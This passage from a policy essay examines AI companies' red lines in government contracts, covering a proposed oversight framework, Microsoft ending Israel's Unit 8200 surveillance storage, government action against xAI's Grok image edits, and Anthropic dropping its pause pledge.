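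Turner had drafted an alternative while still at Google and later published it as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (Turner, 2026). It contains two red lines. The first rules out systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack, but exempts automatic defences against incoming weapons. The second forbids using bulk data, including data an agency has bought, to profile people who are not already under individual investigation. For people in the United States, an analyst would need a judge's approval. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would check compliance with the first line. Work related to either line would have to run in the cloud, where the supplier could monitor and suspend it.

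This is narrower and easier to check than Google's 2018 list. It still leaves a lot to judgement, because a review body would decide case by case whether human control was "appropriate", though Turner does define the word. An identifiable person must form an independent judgement about each attack, and a system fails if it recommends targets too fast for anyone to assess them properly. He says that Google's policy staff never evaluated the draft. He also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected it and that xAI would still have supplied its model. He hoped that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might have formed a coalition if Google had shown some independence earlier.

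Even a well-drafted line may be hard to enforce. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main federal procurement rules. As Lawfare explains, the safeguards and dispute procedures in these agreements are whatever the two sides negotiated. Without seeing the full agreement, outsiders cannot tell whether a supplier could enforce its red lines.

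#### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 the *Guardian* and the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) says the unit began doing this in 2022 because it lacked the capacity to hold an entire population's calls itself. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

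Microsoft could not settle the matter by listening to the recordings, because it had also promised not to look at customers' content in such an investigation. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff, the company's president, Smith (2025), explained that investigators had examined Microsoft's own financial records, documents and emails, and had found support for parts of the story. Smith acknowledged that the journalists' sources had information that Microsoft could not get. As recently as May, after an earlier review, Microsoft had said it believed it was keeping its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza. If the reports are right, a customer had broken Microsoft's rule for about three years without the company realising.

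On 25 September Microsoft switched off specified storage and AI services but kept providing cybersecurity to Israel. An absolute rule against one use therefore did not end the company's other cooperation with the country.

The surveillance probably continued. According to a later *Guardian* report, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft acted. The report also cites intelligence sources who said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Israeli military officials told newspapers that they had backed up the data and that the cut-off had not harmed their operations, though they would have had reason to say this even if it had.

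The break-even test is simple here. One company's storage is much like another's, so H was about equal to h. Substitution was nearly certain, and Microsoft lost little safety cooperation. Its refusal therefore reduced harm only if d was above zero, meaning that it discouraged similar programmes later. It may have, because other agencies now know that an American supplier will sometimes cut off a military customer. But the refusal could also leave security agencies with no supplier that could object, because, as Berger warns, they may react by avoiding private suppliers, especially foreign ones.

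Berger also asks where Microsoft would draw its line. If it objects to the surveillance itself and not just to hosting the recordings, it might have to worry about an analyst who lists suspects in Excel. Another question is whether Microsoft applies its rule to its own government, though Smith wrote that it had done so in every country. In May 2026 the Pentagon accepted technology from Microsoft and seven other companies on classified networks for "lawful operational use", the phrase in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Bulk analysis of purchased data can be lawful in the United States, so that phrase may conflict with Microsoft's rule. It is unclear from the announcement which would prevail.

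#### Governments and Grok

In the dispute over Grok, governments defended the red line, while an AI developer wanted fewer limits. Around the end of 2025, users of X, the social network owned by xAI, began asking Grok to alter photographs to make real people appear nearly naked. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. Users posted the results publicly, often in reply to the person in the picture.

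On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office said this insulted victims because it made creating unlawful images a premium service. The change may have been meant to make abusers easier to trace, but it looked like a taboo trade-off, in which X sold access to a forbidden act for a monthly fee. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and on 12 January Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X.

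Elon Musk had accused critics of looking for an excuse for censorship, but on 14 January X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok on X to edit real people into revealing clothing. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later, and the European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access to Grok within weeks.

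The threats did not make xAI more resistant. This fits the idea that its leaders had only a strong preference for few restrictions, but one case cannot prove it. The governments also had advantages that Anthropic and Microsoft lacked. Their demand was narrow, and many governments could cite existing laws on intimate images or child abuse. Officials could check compliance by typing a request. They could fine xAI or block it from a whole country, and xAI could not switch to a more lenient regulator and keep the same users.

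Users could still find substitutes, since other "nudifying" apps exist and people can run image models on their own computers. But those tools take more effort and do not post the result under the victim's photograph, where a large audience can see it. Making a harmful act less convenient can prevent much of it.

The restrictions also failed in some cases. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in mid and late January still obtained sexualised images of people, even after telling it that those people had not consented. The reporters could discover this within weeks of X's announcement because the line was easy to check, whereas an equivalent failure on a classified network might stay hidden for years.

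### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has also dropped an absolute commitment of its own. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up with their abilities. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic now says it would delay development under narrower conditions, which depend partly on whether it is ahead of its competitors. It also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks, and it separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

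Anthropic released the new policy on the day Hegseth gave Amodei the Pentagon's ultimatum, so it weakened one firm commitment in the same week that it defended two others. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* quotes co-founder Jared Kaplan's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Kaplan's reasoning resembles the break-even test. If Anthropic paused and its rivals did not, someone else would soon build the more powerful model, so r would be near 100 per cent. If the rivals were also less careful, H would exceed h, and the pause would increase the danger. The weak point is the assumption that the rivals are less careful. Every developer has a motive to believe that about its competitors, and a firm promise is supposed to guard against such beliefs.

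The same reasoning could have led Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's clause, since xAI had already done so. But the two commitments have different purposes. A pause is meant to prevent a catastrophe, so it fails if another company causes one. A refusal to take part in mass surveillance is meant to keep Anthropic out of it, so it succeeds even if the government finds another supplier, just as the doctor keeps her rule when the execution goes ahead. A less flattering difference is that Anthropic could have lost its place in the industry by pausing, while the Pentagon contract was a tiny part of its business.

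Tech Policy Press concludes that Americans are relying on the preferences of whoever runs Anthropic, and that a new chief executive or board could quietly revise its contracts. It adds that public shareholders will make a costly red line harder to justify. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors can weigh a public purpose against profit, so the law does not force them either to give up the line or to keep it. Abiri (2026) argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that voluntary principles last until they become inconvenient, and gives the example of OpenAI. Sam Altman had called advertising a last resort, but in January 2026 the company announced personalised advertisements.

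A developer can make its promises harder to drop without making them permanent. Turner's draft would have required the company to give AI staff 30 days' notice before any change to the body that reviewed contracts, along with a list of unresolved breaches. Each year, the body would also have told these staff how often management had overruled it. Such rules would not have stopped Google from abandoning its weapons ban in 2025, but they would have given its employees a month to object before the ban ended.
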